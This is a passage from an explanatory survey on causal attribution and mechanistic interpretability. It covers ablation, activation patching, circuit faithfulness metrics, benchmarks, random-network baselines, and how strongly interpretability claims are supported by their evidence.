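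In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take the causal graph as given and use it to pass credit from each feature back to its causes. Their synthetic benchmark calculates how intervening on each feature would change the model's expected output, then compares the ranking of these effects with each attribution method's ranking. For features with no causes among the other features, their method matched the reference ranking almost perfectly, causal Shapley values came close, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The two leading methods also received the simulation's true causal equations, so the result shows what correct causal knowledge adds, not how to get it. The benchmark measures effects on the model's output, as in a test of causal Shapley values, not effects on the target.

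Michiels and colleagues tested their method on real data from blood cells that other researchers had either exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein, or left untreated. A network used gene activity to predict whether each cell had been exposed. Their method ranked the regulatory genes that responded to the protein higher than integrated gradients did, but integrated gradients was better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and untreated cells. No gene caused the exposure, because the experimenters decided which cells to treat. The attributions therefore can't identify causes of the exposure that the network predicts, though they may help to trace how the response spreads from gene to gene.

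Michiels and colleagues also tested their method with graphs that contained errors. Adding false links worsened the results only slightly, but removing or reversing true links did more damage. An unmeasured common cause biased the size of the attributions. The researchers describe the highlighted genes as candidates for experiments, not established causes.

### What would settle the claim

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changes the feature itself. The bank could pick 1,000 of 2,000 borrowers at random to take the budgeting course, keep the rest out of it, and compare repayment. If 75% of the first group and 65% of the second repay, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14, which would exclude both zero and 28 points. Random assignment keeps unmeasured diligence from biasing the estimate. The estimate includes any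 effect the course has through income, because the experiment doesn't hold income fixed. The experiment also doesn't require a predictive model.

Nobody can assign ages at random, and assigning people to poverty would be unethical. The alternative to an experiment is a causal graph with a defense of each link it includes or omits. For the course, the bank would need evidence that income came first, perhaps from salary records before and after, and a reason to think that diligence doesn't explain the remaining association. It should also report how the estimate changes under rival graphs. If it can't establish whether the course raises income, it should publish both estimates, 0.10 and 0.28, and state that an unmeasured common cause could make both wrong.

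## Removing features inside a network

Editing an input field shows how the output depends on that field, but not how the network computes the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside neural networks, therefore remove components of the network itself, which they call ablation. Ablation raises the earlier disputes about replacement values, redundancy and causes. It also adds a new difficulty, since a network's components don't come with names like the fields of a loan application.

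Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. Each layer of a transformer turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features in several places:

- A neuron is a single number in one of those lists.
- A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as one that is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones.
- An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones.
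- A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers say performs a particular task.
- A sparse-autoencoder feature is one of the many directions that a second network, the autoencoder, learns in order to rebuild activations from only a few directions at a time.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Suppose a network has two neurons that both equal 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and its output copies the first neuron. A probe on the second neuron always predicts the review's sentiment correctly, but changing that neuron never changes the output. The probe has found an association, like the one between monthly salary and the score of a model that reads only annual salary.

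A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict, to some extent, whether each sentence was positive. The activations presumably still contain some information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use that.

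The paper recommends running the same analysis on random copies of the network. If a probe does better on the trained network than on all of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. That would be evidence that training made the concept easier to read, but it would not show that the network uses the concept, because the unused neuron in the example above could pass the same test.

### Ablation and patching

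Researchers test whether a network uses a component by changing that component's activation. A common test case is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Suppose the activation h of one attention head is 5 on this prompt and 1 on similar prompts where the answer is "John", with an average of 3. Suppose also that the logit difference is 2h − 6. An ablation then has three steps:

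1. Run the network on the prompt and record the logit difference, which is 4.
2. Run it again, but overwrite h when the calculation reaches that head.
3. Let the later layers continue from the new value, and compare the results.

| Method | New value of h | Logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 | 10 |
| Mean ablation, using the average over many prompts | 3 | 0 | 4 |
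| Resample ablation, using the value from a "John" prompt | 1 | −4 | 8 |

Zero ablation takes h outside its usual range, and the network's output then favors "John" more strongly than on any real prompt. It also removes information that is the same on every prompt. Here, h is always 3 plus or minus 2. The constant 3 might signal to later layers that the next word is a name, while the varying part indicates which name. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, and resample ablation replaces it with the opposite value.

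Activation patching means overwriting an activation with its value from another run, so resample ablation is one form of it. Researchers also patch in the other direction, for example by running the network on a "John" prompt and inserting the value 5 from the "Mary" prompt. If the answer changes to "Mary", the head's value is enough to change it in that setting. Ablation tests whether the network needs the head's value, but redundancy can hide that need, as in the salary and guarantor example.

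### How circuit scores depend on the method

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. In the best-known example, Wang and colleagues tested a circuit they had identified for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2, an early language model. With the other components set to their mean activations, the circuit kept 87% of the full network's logit difference.

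Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much that figure depended on the procedure. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. Replacing activations with resampled values generally gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and ablating at every word position also lowered the scores. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different procedure.

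A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages (50% and 200%) gives 125%. A circuit can therefore get a good average score while matching the network badly on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

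They also used tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuit should have been beyond dispute. One of these networks computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which doesn't depend on the text. Zero ablation destroys that information and makes the network fail, whereas resampling replaces it with identical information and changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

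This difference had affected an earlier comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms. The algorithms used resampling, but the researchers had compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. As with the two-input OR model, knowing the network completely was not enough to determine what counted as important.

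### A common benchmark and a planted circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fix these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Every prompt comes with a set of altered prompts that supply the replacement activations. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(network) − m(nothing)]

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component has been ablated. If the network scores 4, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated network −4, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The percentage that Wang and colleagues used would be 50%.

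The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and reports the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is best. It also includes a network trained to perform the name task with a circuit specified in advance. For that network, it reports the probability that a connection in that circuit ranks above one outside it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, name task (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, name task (lower is better) |
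|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradient estimate of mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching each connection separately gives its exact effect. This method was nearly perfect on GPT-2 but worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, or that the effects of single connections don't predict what happens when many are ablated together. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar activations without intervening on the network, did fairly well on the planted circuit but barely beat random scores on Qwen.

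Of the two gradient estimates, the one using means did slightly better on the planted circuit but much worse on GPT-2, where the benchmark tests circuits by patching. A method has an advantage if it searches with the same kind of ablation that the test uses. Comparing against the planted circuit reduces this advantage, but that column covers only one circuit for one task, so small differences in it mean little.

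Another part of the benchmark tests whether a feature represents a particular step in a calculation. In 17 + 25, for example, the units add up to more than 9, so the network might store a "carry" of 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If researchers have found the carry feature, patching its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons on these tests. In Gemma-2, patching the answer to school science questions produced the expected result 70% of the time with autoencoder features, 82% with neurons and 88% with directions trained for the purpose. Those directions were trained to maximise the same score that the benchmark reports, which partly explains their lead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that more flexible nonlinear methods improved on these results in a competition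 based on the benchmark. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a sufficiently flexible search can score well on patching tests even if the network doesn't work as proposed.

### Random networks and rival circuits

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested another common way of judging sparse-autoencoder features. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words about the sea". It then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

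They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks therefore preserved enough of the text's structure to produce features that were easy to describe.

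This doesn't mean that the trained model's features were meaningless. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas the trained model's later layers had features that responded to a wider range. The description score didn't capture that difference. The score separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear gap between the two. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely report a random baseline.

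Ablation doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, was trained to detect whether two inputs differ, as in the coin example. The researchers deleted every possible set of components and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

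Some of these circuits may differ only by an idle connection, so the count may exaggerate the number of distinct explanations. But the researchers also tested two different algorithms for the task, and both matched the network perfectly under patching. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this kind of search also finds many incompatible explanations for random networks.

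### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's three levels to these problems in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

- Association: if a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be read from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network may affect both.
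- Intervention: if overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals).
- Counterfactual: for one prompt that produced a harmful answer, researchers may ask which change to the activations would have produced a refusal. The answer applies to that run and need not apply to other prompts.

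The paper lists common claims that go beyond their evidence.

| What the evidence shows | What researchers may claim |
|---|---|
| A probe can read a concept | The model computes with that concept |
| A feature varies with a behaviour | The feature causes the behaviour |
| One circuit reproduces a behaviour | It is the only circuit for that behaviour |
| A component is enough to produce a behaviour | The behaviour requires that component |
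| An effect occurs on the tested prompts | The mechanism works the same way elsewhere |
| One direction predicts a concept best | The concept consists of that direction alone |
| An autoencoder rebuilds activations accurately | Its features are the network's true features |

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity they are trying to measure), the interventions they allow, and the rival explanations their evidence can't exclude. "This direction controls refusal" would become something like "adding this direction at layer 12, at a stated strength, raises the refusal rate on these 500 prompts by 30 percentage points". Readers could then see that the claim doesn't cover other prompts or other directions.

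In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They acknowledge that such words may only reflect convention, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in current practice, which seems too pessimistic for claims about components. A researcher can rerun a prompt with one head set to zero, just as the bank can rerun an edited loan application. It is much harder to say what would have happened if the model had "recognised the request as harmful", because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

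The abstract that ICML published for *Position* goes further and describes counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. But such predictions need not rely on an intervention, and researchers can check them by running the model on new examples.

### Predicting behaviour without a causal test

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, propose judging an interpretation by how well it predicts a model's response to new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify the training strings equally well either by checking that there were as many opening as closing parentheses or by checking that the parentheses were properly nested. For the test, the researchers kept strings such as ")(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

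The researchers used only the familiar kind of string to look for attention heads that distinguished the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. This was true within both the two-layer and the three-layer models, so depth alone didn't explain it. They found a similar pattern in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow on new sentences.

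The researchers ablated all the heads in the parentheses models by forcing them to attend equally to every earlier symbol. As expected, this weakened the nesting rule in models whose heads always focused on nesting violations. But it strengthened the rule in models whose heads' focus depended on how the string ended, even though these heads were just as closely associated with nesting. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads made almost no difference.

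These heads can indicate which rule a model follows without carrying out that rule. The parentheses experiment also shows that the measured effect of an ablation can depend on the test inputs. Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have wrongly concluded that the heads were unimportant.

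This approach has not been shown to work outside such controlled settings. Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules in advance and could compare hundreds of models, whereas the developer of a large language model usually has one model and no list of the rules it might have learned. The predictive signs can also change with the data. A quarter of the heads whose focus depended on the string's ending switched to consistently highlighting violations on the new strings.

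Developers also can't rely on accurate prediction to decide what to change. To stop a model from applying the nesting rule, they might disable the heads that predict it, but in many of these models that would have strengthened the rule.
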